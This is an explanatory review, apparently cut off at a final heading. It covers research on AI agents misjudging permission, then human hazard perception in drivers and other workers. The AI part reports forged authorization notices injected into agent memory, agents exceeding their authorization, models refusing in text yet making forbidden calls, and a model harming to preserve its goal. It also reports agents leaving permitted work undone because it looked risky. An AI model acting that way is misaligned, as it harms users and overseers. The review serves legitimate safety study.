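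A false claim of permission can be more effective than pressure at getting a model to approve a risky action. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) had models decide whether to approve 40 risky actions that would be acceptable with verified authorization. Each action came with a short note that either made no claim about permission or stated that the action was authorized. The claim was labeled "unverified", left unlabeled or labeled "verified". The table shows how often five of the 11 models approved.

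| Model | No claim | Claim labelled unverified | Claim with no label | Claim labelled verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

The first four models approved the action less often when the claim of authorization was labeled "unverified", but without the label they approved it about as often as when someone had verified the claim. Qwen2.5 3B approved almost everything once the note mentioned authorization, even when the claim was labeled "unverified".

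The label didn't make the models better at telling good requests from bad ones. It also reduced Llama's approval of 16 safe requests from 70% to 40%. Instructing models to reject unverified claims helped some, but others remained vulnerable or began refusing legitimate requests.

The label can disappear without an attacker. Hu passed the notes through one model that summarized them and another that shortened them for storage, and this process often removed the label or separated it from the claim. Three models then approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with 0% to 5% when the label was intact.

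### Instructions planted in other text

Agents read web pages, documents and stored notes, any of which may contain instructions from an attacker. These instructions don't count as permission, because they don't come from the user, but they reach the model in the same input as the user's instructions.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes tests in which forged notices of authority reached a file-management agent through its memory. The researchers ran 50 prompts on 29 endpoints, the services through which developers use a model. The agents issued a delete call in 1.2% of trials on average, under a scoring rule fixed in advance. The rate was 1.8% in a later evaluation of 15 models with new prompts and a stricter policy.

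These averages understate the danger, because an attacker who can try several attacks needs only one that works. Some attacks succeeded in 40% to 100% of trials on particular models, and the rates changed between periods of testing.

Some models could identify a forged claim of authority if asked to inspect it. But a model can't tell from the text alone whether such a claim is genuine, since a forger can copy any wording a real notice would use. The paper therefore recommends a check outside the model. It also cautions that if a model expresses doubt but still makes the tool call, this doesn't necessarily mean it judged correctly whether it had permission and then failed to act on that judgment.

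### The same action with and without permission

*Same Action, Different Justification* (ICML 2026) isolates the effect of real permission. Its benchmark pairs cases that end in the same irreversible action, with the same tool, target and parameters. Only one case in each pair has a verified chain of instructions leading back to a user who requested the action.

A safeguard separates a pair if it allows the justified action and blocks the unjustified one. Keyword checks separated none of the pairs. They read only the call, which is the same for both actions in a pair, so they must give the same answer for both.

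A language model that also saw the user's input separated the pairs in the two of five families where the input revealed what the user wanted, but separated none in the other three. *Same Action, Different Justification* reports that three stronger models still failed when the decision depended on whether anyone could verify the chain of instructions, mostly by allowing the unjustified action.

The paper's own safeguard separated every pair, but it received trusted records of where each instruction came from and what the user had delegated. Those records were enough to decide these cases, so the perfect score doesn't show that the safeguard assesses danger better than the language models do.

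In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) let agents look for the evidence themselves. They wrote four versions of each of 1,000 workflows, varying whether the task looked risky and whether the agent had permission. The two hardest versions are permitted tasks that look risky and forbidden tasks that look routine.

| Model | Completed permitted tasks that look risky | Handled forbidden tasks that look routine safely |
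|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 almost never took a forbidden action when it looked routine, but they often seem to have left permitted work undone because it looked risky. GPT-5.5 handled both versions correctly in at most about 29% of the workflows.

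Lack of ability doesn't explain this well. The "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 90.2% of the risky-looking permitted tasks, compared with 37.1% for the standard version, so a model of that size can complete most of them. The uncensored version was also much less safe on the forbidden tasks.

Yang and colleagues conclude that current safety mechanisms work largely like a general setting for caution. This explanation is incomplete, since every model in the table went ahead more often with permission than without it. Language models simulated the tools and scored the runs. Human helpfulness scores were within one point of the automatic ones in 91% of comparisons, but on a 0-to-3 scale, one point can separate a pass from a fail.

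The agents may have had the evidence they needed but not used it well. The researchers trained a small module that uses what has happened in the run so far to rewrite an agent's reasoning just before the agent acts. Across ten configurations, the module raised completion of permitted tasks that looked risky by an average of 18.2 points and safety on forbidden tasks that looked routine by 5.4 points.

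*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reverses the usual framing test by changing the consequences instead of the wording. In each of its 91 pairs of tasks, exceeding the user's authorization causes direct harm to safety or privacy in one task but not in the other. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs overall, and in 10.5% with the best configuration, which used GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates were similar whether or not the action caused direct harm, so such agents could look reliable in a framing test simply because they pay little attention to consequences.

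### Refusals in text and forbidden calls

Framing can also affect a model's words and its tool calls differently. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models harmful requests in fields such as medicine, finance and law, most of them disguised with known techniques for getting around safety training. The forbidden tool calls mainly retrieved sensitive data, so the test concerns authorization more than reversibility.

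Each request came with one of three system prompts. One was neutral, one told the model to check that its actions were authorized, and one encouraged it to use its tools. The requests and the forbidden calls stayed the same across all three. The table shows the share of runs without any forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral | Safety reminder | Encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
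| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

All six models sometimes refused in text but made the forbidden call anyway. When encouraged to use tools, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of its refusals. Even with the safety reminder, there were 219 such cases across the six models.

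The percentages in the table partly reflect how often each model used tools at all. With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek unexpectedly improved under encouragement because it made fewer calls of every kind. On legitimate requests, the scoring rules flagged 3.8% of runs overall, but 14.2% of DeepSeek's.

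Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final message, which the model writes after its tool calls. A model may have fetched the data, recognised that it was sensitive and then declined to pass it on. Refusing at that point limits the harm from reading a medical record, but it is too late to prevent a payment or a deletion.

However, a model's written refusals and its tool calls are partly linked. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied seven small open models that could fetch a web page to help with a harmful request. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the calls they made. Training models to refuse such requests in plain text also reduced calls in three of the trained versions that could still use tools normally. When the researchers pushed the activations along a direction for refusing in text, the rate of calling changed in four of the seven models,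 but it did not always change in the same way.

### Harmful options that are stated or left to be inferred

A test can also vary how obvious a harmful option is. For *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) wrote 94 scenarios in which a model could preserve its assigned goal only by doing harm. They presented the same conflicts to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in several forms.

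In three versions, the model worked as an agent in a simulated mailbox:

- When the relevant messages were open and the prompt stated that the harmful action was the only way to preserve the goal, the agent took it in 45.3% of runs.
- When the messages were open but the agent had to infer which action would preserve the goal, the rate was 25.4%.
- When the agent also had to find the messages, the rate was 2.8%.

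The last figure looks reassuring, but in 84% of those runs the agent neither took the harmful action nor refused it. Jaipersaud and Creager separate the two factors with the formula

*P(harm) = P(resolve) × P(harm | resolve)*,

where "resolve" means that the agent ended with either the harmful action or a refusal. Only 16% of the runs reached that point, so the agent chose harm in about 0.028/0.16 = 17.5% of them. A more capable agent that found the relevant messages more often might therefore do more harm, even with the same preferences.

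The two versions differ in more than how obvious the option is. The first also tells the agent that there is no other way, which gives it less reason to look for one and may account for some of the 20-point difference.

The model also chose harm more often when it had to issue a tool call (73.8% of cases) than when it read a complete scenario and described its next action in a sentence (47.8%). A test that only asks a model what it would do could therefore underestimate how often it would make the harmful call.

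Yet a decision written before the call had a strong effect. In a simpler test, Jaipersaud and Creager inserted a one-token answer choosing either harm or refusal, then had the model act. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harm answer and 3% after the refusal. This fits the earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that a written verdict shifts the choice of tool call. The refusals in *Mind the GAP* came after the calls, so they could not affect them. Jaipersaud and Creager tested only one model, which is now old, and the simpler test offered it only two actions.

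### Lost judgment, overridden judgment or false belief

Suppose a misleading framing leads an agent to delete `results_old.csv`. The agent may have misjudged what the deletion would destroy, judged it correctly but gone ahead to finish the task, or known that the file was valuable but wrongly believed that the user had agreed. The file is gone in every case, so counting deletions can't show which of these happened. The renaming experiments by Karamchandani and colleagues have this limitation because they measure only whether attacks succeed.

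PropensityBench provides some evidence that agents override their own judgment. When asked directly, the models answered in more than 99% of scenarios, on average, that the forbidden tool was not allowed, so they evidently knew the rule. Many justified breaking it by citing the importance of the task or the pressure they were under. But a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and a model that answers correctly when asked directly might answer differently after a dozen urgent messages.

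Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning in *Mind the GAP* is closer to the decision. A keyword classifier flagged the model as having identified the risk in 222 of 254 runs with a forbidden call. In one run, the model recognised an attempt at manipulation and resolved to follow proper security practices. It then requested four secret credentials, reasoning that access controls would stop it if the user lacked permission. The model overrode its own judgment and also believed that something else would prevent the harm. That belief would have been false in the runs without such controls.

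Hu's experiment is the clearest evidence of false beliefs about permission, because the action stayed the same while approval changed with what the note claimed. Most of the misses Anthropic examined in Claude Code's classifier were also mistakes about consent. In the hardest pairs of *Same Action, Different Justification*, the models lacked the evidence to form a correct belief.

None of these studies clearly shows an agent losing its judgment of the consequences during a task. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* comes closest, since it reports that risk ratings changed with the wording, but the study involved no tools.

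An experimenter could distinguish the three explanations by pausing an agent just before the call and copying the run. The experimenter would ask the copy what the call will change, whether anyone can undo it and whether the user has permitted it. The original would continue without being asked, because answering might change what it does.

| Answers in the copy | Most likely explanation if the original makes the harmful call |
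|---|---|
| Wrong about the effects | Lost judgment |
| Right about the effects, wrong about permission | False belief about permission |
| Right about both | Overridden judgment |

The experimenter would need to repeat this with the original wording. If the model's answers were wrong there too, it never had the judgment that the framing was supposed to disrupt.

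## How people learn to notice hazards

A driver who brakes too late, like an agent that deletes the wrong file, may have missed the danger or may have seen it and thought it harmless. Psychologists have tried to distinguish these failures in several settings, including building sites, but most of the evidence comes from driving. New drivers have almost no experience of traffic hazards, and researchers can test them safely with video. New drivers generally get better at perceiving hazards with experience and training, but it's less certain that better test scores lead to fewer crashes.

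### How the tests work

The standard video test uses footage filmed from the driver's seat. Researchers usually define a hazard as another road user who could collide with the camera car unless its driver slows down or steers away. A viewer's score is their average time to click or press a button after a hazard first becomes identifiable. If the viewer doesn't respond in time, the hazard counts as a miss.

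Raftery and Wundersitz (2026), in *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*, describe a scoring method used in the official British licence test. Each hazard has a response window, which closes when it would be too late to avoid a collision. Viewers earn five points for responding in the first of the window's five segments, one point for responding in the last and none for responding outside the window. A driver with unusually good foresight may therefore respond before the window opens and get no credit.

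A button press also doesn't show what the viewer reacted to. Someone might press because of a parked van when the real hazard is a cyclist. Some tests therefore have people click on the hazard itself. Others use eye tracking to record how soon a viewer first looks at the hazard and for how long. Eye tracking helps to separate seeing from responding, but it records only where the eyes point, so *Effects of Cognitive, Simulator, and Real-World Training on Novice Driver Gaze Behaviour* distinguishes eye movements from attention.

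In a hazard prediction test, the clip stops just as the hazard begins to develop, the screen goes black, and the viewer is asked "What happens next?" The clip must not stop so early that nobody has enough information to answer, or so late that everyone can see the hazard. The black screen also matters. Raftery and Wundersitz cite two studies that left the last frame visible and found no difference between novices and experienced drivers, probably because a still picture gives everyone time to search it.

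### Detecting, appraising and responding

These tests measure several abilities at once. To detect a hazard, drivers must scan the road, look where hazards can appear and recognize what is there. To appraise it, they must judge how likely and how serious a collision is, whether they could cope, and how much risk they are willing to accept. To respond, they must choose an action and carry it out, though a video test doesn't measure how well they handle a car.

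Two drivers may see a pedestrian at the same moment but respond at different times because one of them expects the pedestrian to wait. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the ability to recognize hazards from the willingness to report them. Lehtonen, Airaksinen and colleagues (2017), in *Game-based situation awareness training for child and adult cyclists*, measured that ability with the formula

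*d′ = Φ<sup>−1</sup>(hit rate) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(false-alarm rate)*.

The hit rate is recall, and *Φ<sup>−1</sup>* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A viewer who flags 80% of hazards and 20% of harmless places has a *d′* of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. A viewer who flags 60% of hazards and 8% of harmless places has a *d′* of 0.25 + 1.41 = 1.66. The two are almost equally good at telling hazards from harmless places, but the second needs stronger evidence before responding.

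### Novices and experienced drivers

Novice and experienced drivers can differ greatly in how well they notice hazards. Gharib, Zare-Sadeghi and colleagues (2020), in *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers*, tested 15 men who had held a licence for less than six months and 16 who had driven for more than ten years. The men watched 35 clips of about eight seconds each while a scanner recorded their brain activity using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen.

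| | Novices | Experienced drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of men | 15 | 16 |
| Mean age | 22 | 41 |
| Mean response time | 3.58 seconds | 1.32 seconds |
| Hazards missed | 39.67% | 11.42% |

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 31 metres in the extra 2.26 seconds that the novices took.

The experienced drivers had more activity in visual areas at the back of the brain and in regions involved in attention and decisions, such as the anterior cingulate cortex. Gharib and colleagues attribute the experienced drivers' better performance to these differences. But the groups were small, and they differed in age by almost 20 years, so the study can't separate the effects of experience from those of age.

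*Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* (Sun and Hua, 2019) compared 40 novices, who had been driving for an average of nine months, with 35 drivers who averaged 13 years of experience. The experienced drivers responded to more of the 24 hazards and responded faster. They were also older, with an average age of 40 compared with 23 for the novices, so age may explain part of the difference here too.

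The response times in Sun and Hua's study also include misses. When a driver didn't respond to a hazard, the researchers substituted a time three standard deviations above the average for that clip. A driver who missed several hazards would therefore get a slow average even if they responded quickly to the rest.

### Tests that find no difference

Some tests fail to separate novices from experienced drivers. In one study that Raftery and Wundersitz review, drivers in Spain, China and the UK watched 30 clips. Experience made no difference when drivers pressed a button, but experienced drivers did better when the clips stopped and they predicted what came next. A later study with British drivers found that experienced drivers did better on both types of test, and the gap was larger in the button test. The conflicting results suggest that the choice of clips matters as well as the type of test.

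A Norwegian study found no difference between novice and experienced drivers, but it had 130 novices and only 28 experienced drivers, which makes a real difference harder to detect. Definitions of the two groups also vary, with some researchers counting people with nearly eight years of driving as novices and others counting people with one year as experienced.

*Driving Hazard Perception Components* (Habibzadeh, Yarmohammadian and Sadeghi-Bazargani, 2023) pooled results from many studies and found almost the same estimate for experienced drivers (3.26) as for beginners (3.42). Their uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. However, chance does not explain about 89% of the variation between the studies, so the averages probably combine tests that measure different things.

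The way researchers usually build these tests may also exaggerate the gap. They often try out many clips and keep those on which experienced drivers clearly do better, for example by at least 0.2 seconds. This is reasonable for a licence test, which needs to identify weak drivers, but the resulting gap will usually be larger than it would be for a random sample of hazards on the road.

### Seeing a hazard and responding late

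Studies suggest that much of novice drivers' delay in responding to hazards comes from appraising them rather than from seeing them late. Sun and Hua cite eye-tracking studies in which young novices first looked at hazards about as early as experienced drivers did. Other studies found that novices took longer to respond after they had looked. An experiment using signal detection theory found that untrained novices needed stronger evidence before calling a situation hazardous.

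If so, novices should also rate hazards as less dangerous. Sun and Hua tested this by replaying each clip and asking drivers to rate the risk from 1 to 5. Novices did give lower ratings. Some earlier studies had also found lower ratings among novices, while others had found no difference.

But the ratings explained little of the delay. For hazards that were hidden at first, driving experience accounted for 17.8% of the variation in response times, and risk ratings for only another 3.2%. For fully visible hazards, the ratings did not significantly predict response times. Drivers also gave their ratings after watching the clip a second time, when they already knew how the situation developed, so a novice might have recognized the danger only in hindsight.

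### Visible and hidden hazards

Researchers call a hazard overt if it is in full view from the start, such as a pedestrian walking towards a crossing. Covert hazards are partly or wholly hidden, such as a child behind a parked van, so a driver has to infer them from precursors. The van is a precursor because someone could step out from behind it. Lehtonen and colleagues also distinguish acute hazards, which require an immediate reaction, from latent ones, which a driver can still anticipate from cues.

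In *Analysis of hazard perception characteristics based on driving behavior*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tested 35 drivers in a simulator with three overt and three covert hazards. In one covert case, trees hid a pedestrian who then stepped onto a crossing. Drivers braked in 86% of the covert cases and about two-thirds of the overt ones, but they tended to brake earlier for overt hazards and were more likely to collide with covert ones.

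Some drivers who didn't brake for overt hazards may have noticed them early and already slowed down enough, so the lower rate of braking doesn't mean that drivers missed these hazards more often. When a visible car moved into the driver's lane, those who didn't brake were travelling at an average of 46 km/h, compared with 59 km/h for those who did.

Hidden hazards may also explain why studies disagree about how novices look for hazards. The studies cited by Sun and Hua found little difference between novice and experienced drivers in when they first looked at a hazard. But Lehtonen and colleagues cite research in which experienced drivers looked earlier, and at more of the cues that a hazard might appear. Both findings could be true if novices quickly notice a pedestrian on the road but pay less attention to a bus that might be hiding one.

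Some evidence goes against that explanation. If experience mainly helped drivers anticipate hidden hazards, the gap between novices and experienced drivers should be larger for hidden hazards than for visible ones. In Sun and Hua's study, it was slightly larger for visible ones. Experience therefore seems to help with more than reading precursors, perhaps by helping drivers predict what a visible road user will do.

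### Brunswik's lens model

Risk cues are observable features that a person uses as signs of danger, such as a stopped bus, a blocked view or a ball rolling into the road. The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed the lens model to describe how people use observable cues to judge something they can't observe directly. The model gets its name because the cues stand between the world and the judgment, as a lens stands between an object and its image.

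Let *Y<sub>e</sub>* be the actual danger in a scene, *Y<sub>s</sub>* the driver's judgment of it and *X<sub>i</sub>* one of the cues. The model uses correlations, which range from −1 to 1:

- Cue validity is *r(X<sub>i</sub>, Y<sub>e</sub>)*, or how well the cue predicts the actual danger.
- Cue use is *r(X<sub>i</sub>, Y<sub>s</sub>)*, or how closely the driver's judgment follows the cue.
- Achievement is *r<sub>a</sub> = r(Y<sub>e</sub>, Y<sub>s</sub>)*, or how well the judgment matches the danger.

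Later researchers combined these parts in the lens model equation:

*r<sub>a</sub> = G R<sub>e</sub> R<sub>s</sub> + C √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)*.

*R<sub>e</sub>* measures how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the danger, and *R<sub>s</sub>* measures how well such a sum can predict the driver's judgments. *G* measures how closely the driver's weights match the ones that work best. The last term covers any agreement between judgment and danger that the weighted sums leave out, such as agreement due to two cues that matter only in combination.

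In an example with invented numbers, two drivers judge scenes from two cues that are unrelated to each other:

| Cue | Validity | Novice's use | Experienced driver's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked view near a crossing | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Heavy traffic | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Here *R<sub>e</sub>* is √(0.6² + 0.2²) = 0.63, and *R<sub>s</sub>* is 0.82 for both drivers, so they apply their own rules equally consistently. But *G* is only 0.54 for the novice, compared with almost 1 for the experienced driver. If *C* is zero, the novice's achievement is 0.54 × 0.63 × 0.82 = 0.28 and the experienced driver's is 0.52. The novice's mistake is to rely on how busy the road looks, which is only weakly related to the danger.

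A driver who weighted both cues perfectly and consistently would still reach only 0.63, because the cues don't predict danger any better than that. To improve further, the driver would have to find better cues or learn how the existing ones combine.

The model describes appraisal better than detection. A novice who never looks towards the crossing would show low use of the blocked view as a cue, and so would one who sees it but attaches no importance to it. The first needs to learn where to look, while the second needs to learn what the view implies.

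### When experience teaches valid cues

Certain conditions must hold for experience to correct how a driver weighs hazards. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the expertise of people such as firefighters, described two in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the learner must have enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to discover those regularities. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence in an intuition is a poor sign that it is sound.

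Robin Hogarth made a related distinction between "kind" and "wicked" learning environments in *Educating Intuition* (2001). Experience tends to improve judgment in kind environments because feedback is accurate and plentiful. When feedback is missing or misleading, as in wicked environments, people can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Drivers learn to notice some hazards more easily than others. Traffic is fairly regular. For example, passengers often cross in front of stopped buses, and cars often brake at junctions. A driver who misjudges a visible car may also get prompt feedback by having to brake hard a moment later. Drivers learn much less from hidden hazards. There is usually no child behind a parked van, so a driver who fails to slow down normally passes without incident and learns nothing about the mistake.

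Training can supply the missing feedback. In Lehtonen and colleagues' game, players watched a clip filmed from a bicycle until a mask covered the picture. They then chose which of two or three marked places had contained a road user who might cross their path, or something that could hide one. Afterwards, the game removed the mask and showed the correct answers.

Players gained five points for choosing a correct place and lost five for missing one. They also gained one point for leaving an empty place unselected. Without that point, the best strategy would have been to select everything.

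Both the 36 children and the 22 adults improved over the game's 30 clips. Each clip was new to them and the order was random, so they couldn't have improved by remembering answers or because the later clips were easier. But the study had no comparison group that played without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the task. An earlier version of the game made players faster but no better at telling targets from empty places.

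### What training achieves

*The efficacy of hazard perception training and education* (Prabhakharan, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 57 papers on training for road users. Training raised drivers' scores by an average of 0.78 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average trained driver would do better than about 78% of untrained drivers. The average effects were 0.97 for cyclists, 0.64 for pedestrians and 0.42 for motorcyclists, although only three studies covered motorcyclists.

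Results varied a lot with the type of training and the skill measured. Training worked more consistently when people actively searched for hazards than when they only watched or listened. Single sessions also gave more consistent results than longer courses, but Prabhakharan and colleagues caution that it's unclear how long the benefits last.

Some of the measured improvement may come from practice at taking the test. In one experiment described by Raftery and Wundersitz, an untrained control group took a second test after an hour and responded a median of 0.12 seconds faster. Many training programmes also closely resemble the test that follows, so a higher score may not mean that people have learned to recognize hazards in unfamiliar scenes.

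The best evidence of transfer comes from a randomized trial in which drivers took six weekly online sessions of 30 minutes. They predicted hazards, analysed real crashes, compared their responses with experts' and practised while driving. An average of eight weeks after the course, cameras and motion sensors in the drivers' own cars showed that they braked hard less often and sped less than a control group.

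A driver who anticipates hazards should need to brake heavily less often, though heavy braking is an imperfect measure because it's sometimes the right response to a hazard. The test used in *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers' hazard perception* is scored partly on clips that predicted heavy braking in everyday driving. Horswill, Hill and colleagues report in *Further down the road* that an online course's effect on novices' hazard perception lasted long enough to be of practical value, and suggest that refresher sessions could extend it.

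### Whether crashes fall

Drivers who are worse at perceiving hazards tend to have a higher risk of crashing. An Australian study covered by Raftery and Wundersitz followed 20,822 young drivers for a year, using official records of tests and crashes. Drivers who had failed the hazard perception test at least twice had 1.83 times the crash risk of those who passed the first time, after adjustment for factors such as risk-taking. The increase appeared in men but not in women. In another study, each extra second of average response time was associated with 21% more crashes over the following year, though drivers reported their own scores and crashes.

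These studies don't show that training prevents crashes, because drivers who do badly on the test may differ in other ways. *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training* (Thomas, Rilea and colleagues, 2016) tested training directly with 5,251 drivers aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their road test in California. Licensing offices alternated weekly between giving a short computer-based course and giving only the course's initial test.

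Drivers who took the course identified an average of 1.98 of the nine hazards beforehand and 6.77 afterwards. But the final test used the same nine scenarios, and the comparison group didn't take it, so the gain doesn't show that the training helped drivers notice hazards in new scenes.

Over the next year, training had no significant overall effect on crashes. Trained men had 23.7% fewer crashes than untrained men. Trained women had 10.7% more than untrained women, but that difference could easily be chance. Thomas and colleagues had planned to compare the sexes, which makes the result for men more credible than one found by searching through subgroups. However, the reduction came entirely from men aged 17 and 18. Trained 16-year-old men had slightly more crashes than untrained ones (0.096 per driver compared with 0.080). Hazard scores before or after training were unrelated to crashes,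 so it is unclear whether the trained men crashed less because they perceived hazards better.

*Driver2020*, a British trial (Weekley, Helman and colleagues, 2024), also found no clear benefit from offering learner drivers online hazard perception training. In their first year of driving alone, the 769 people in the training group reported 0.041 crashes per 1,000 miles and the 925 in the control group reported 0.045, a difference that could be due to chance.

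Only 11% of the learners who were offered the training completed any of its three modules. If the training reduced users' crashes by a quarter, that level of use would lower the whole group's crashes by less than 3%. Use was probably higher among the 769 people in the crash analysis, because 263 users answered a survey three months after passing their driving test. But even if a third of the group had used the training, the reduction would be about 8%, which a trial of this size could easily miss. The pandemic also disrupted driving and left the trial with far fewer participants than planned.

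People who used the training did need slightly fewer attempts (1.19 on average, compared with 1.37) to pass the theory test, which includes hazard perception. But they had chosen to take part, so they may have been more diligent to begin with. Helman and Weekley (2024), in a summary report also titled *Driver2020*, found that learners were more willing to use a programme if they thought it would help them get a licence.

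A licence test might reduce crashes even if preparing for it teaches little. Raftery and Wundersitz suggest that the test may mainly delay solo driving for people who fail, which gives them more time to practise under supervision. In that case, a fall in crashes after a country introduces the test wouldn't show that drivers had become better at noticing hazards.

*A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a trial in Pennsylvania designed to compare crash risk after online hazard training, professional lessons on the road and an unrelated online course. The researchers will follow 333 learners in each group for six months after they get their licences. At the crash rates in the Californian study, each group would have only about 15 crashes in that time. Unless the trial also captures many minor crashes, it can detect only a large effect.

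## Why learned risk cues fail in people

Drivers generally get better at noticing hazards with experience, but in other settings people with years of practice still miss dangers that are in plain view. Some never learned the relevant cue. Others know it but overlook the danger because it is rare, because they have seen the same warning many times, or because someone has disguised it.

### Hazards that workers don't look for

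Uddin, Albert and colleagues (2020), in *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers*, showed photographs of building sites to 287 workers from 57 US workplaces. The workers averaged 13 years in construction. A panel of 17 safety professionals had already listed the hazards in the 16 photographs and sorted them by the kind of energy that could injure someone. Each worker received two photographs at random and reported every hazard they could find.

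| Type of hazard | Examples of the type | Hazards in the photographs | Average share of workers who reported them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Working at height, tools that could fall | 46 | 60% |
| Electrical | Overhead power lines, open electrical panels | 9 | 44% |
| Temperature | Hot surfaces, flammable substances | 10 | 43% |
| Motion | Moving heavy equipment | 27 | 43% |
| Pressure | Gas cylinders, unstable soil in a trench | 5 | 15% |
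| Chemical | Asbestos, fumes | 13 | 9% |
| Radiation | Ultraviolet light from welding | 5 | 5% |

The differences among the first four types could be due to chance, but workers reported each of those types significantly more often than pressure, chemical or radiation hazards. The pressure figure is the least certain because it comes from only five hazards, and its 95% interval runs from 0% to 45%.

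Uddin and colleagues did not test why workers missed some types of hazard more than others. They suggest that US safety campaigns may play a part, because these focus on falls, electrocution and moving equipment. But workers noticed temperature hazards about as often as those, and the main campaign doesn't cover temperature hazards.

Delayed feedback may also contribute. A worker who touches a hot pipe feels the burn immediately, but asbestos causes illness years later, so daily work doesn't provide the prompt feedback about asbestos that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for learning valid cues. The photographs may also exaggerate the gap, because they can't convey the smell of fumes, and because some workers may have known about a hazard but not thought to report it.

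### Rare targets

People searching for a target miss it more often when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained a target and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in experts doing their normal work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the caseload of 14 radiologists who had agreed to take part. Only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read in those months showed cancer. None reported recognizing an added case. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer.

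The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to trained readers.

The settings differed in prevalence, but also in that no patient depended on the laboratory readings. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful in the laboratory, if anything. But knowing that researchers would score their answers could have made them search more carefully.

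### Seeing less or demanding more evidence

People could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from other things, which would lower the *d′* described earlier. They could also start to demand more evidence before reporting a target. Signal detection theory measures this reluctance with the criterion

*c = −½ [Φ<sup>−1</sup>(hit rate) + Φ<sup>−1</sup>(false-alarm rate)]*,

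where a higher value means greater reluctance. In the clinic, the radiologists found 70% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases, which gives a criterion of 0.16. In the laboratory, they found 88% and wrongly flagged 27%, which gives −0.28. Their *d′* was also lower in the clinic (1.37 compared with 1.79), but with only 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases, that difference could be chance.

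Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, while *d′* did not reliably change. Professionals showed about the same shift as novices. The true average shift is probably smaller. Small studies reported larger shifts than large ones, so studies with weak results may have gone unpublished.

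A higher criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. If *p* is the share of cases with a target, the best policy is to report one whenever

*P(evidence | target) / P(evidence | no target) > [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)*.

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold on the right-hand side is 1 when half of the cases contain a target and 99 when 1% do. So it often makes sense to demand more evidence for rare events. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for a 1% event falls back to 1. Raising the threshold becomes an error when people adjust for how rare a danger is but not for how bad it would be.

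*Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) tested whether people miss hazards more often when they are rare, even if the hazards are very dangerous. It reanalysed experiments in which drivers watched road clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether each contained a hazard that needed an immediate response. Hazards appeared in either 50% or 4% of the clips, and 48 other drivers had rated how dangerous each clip was. In the main experiment, drivers missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when hazards were rare. Most of the experiments had only 16 drivers, and real hazards usually give drivers longer to react.

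### Disputes about the cause

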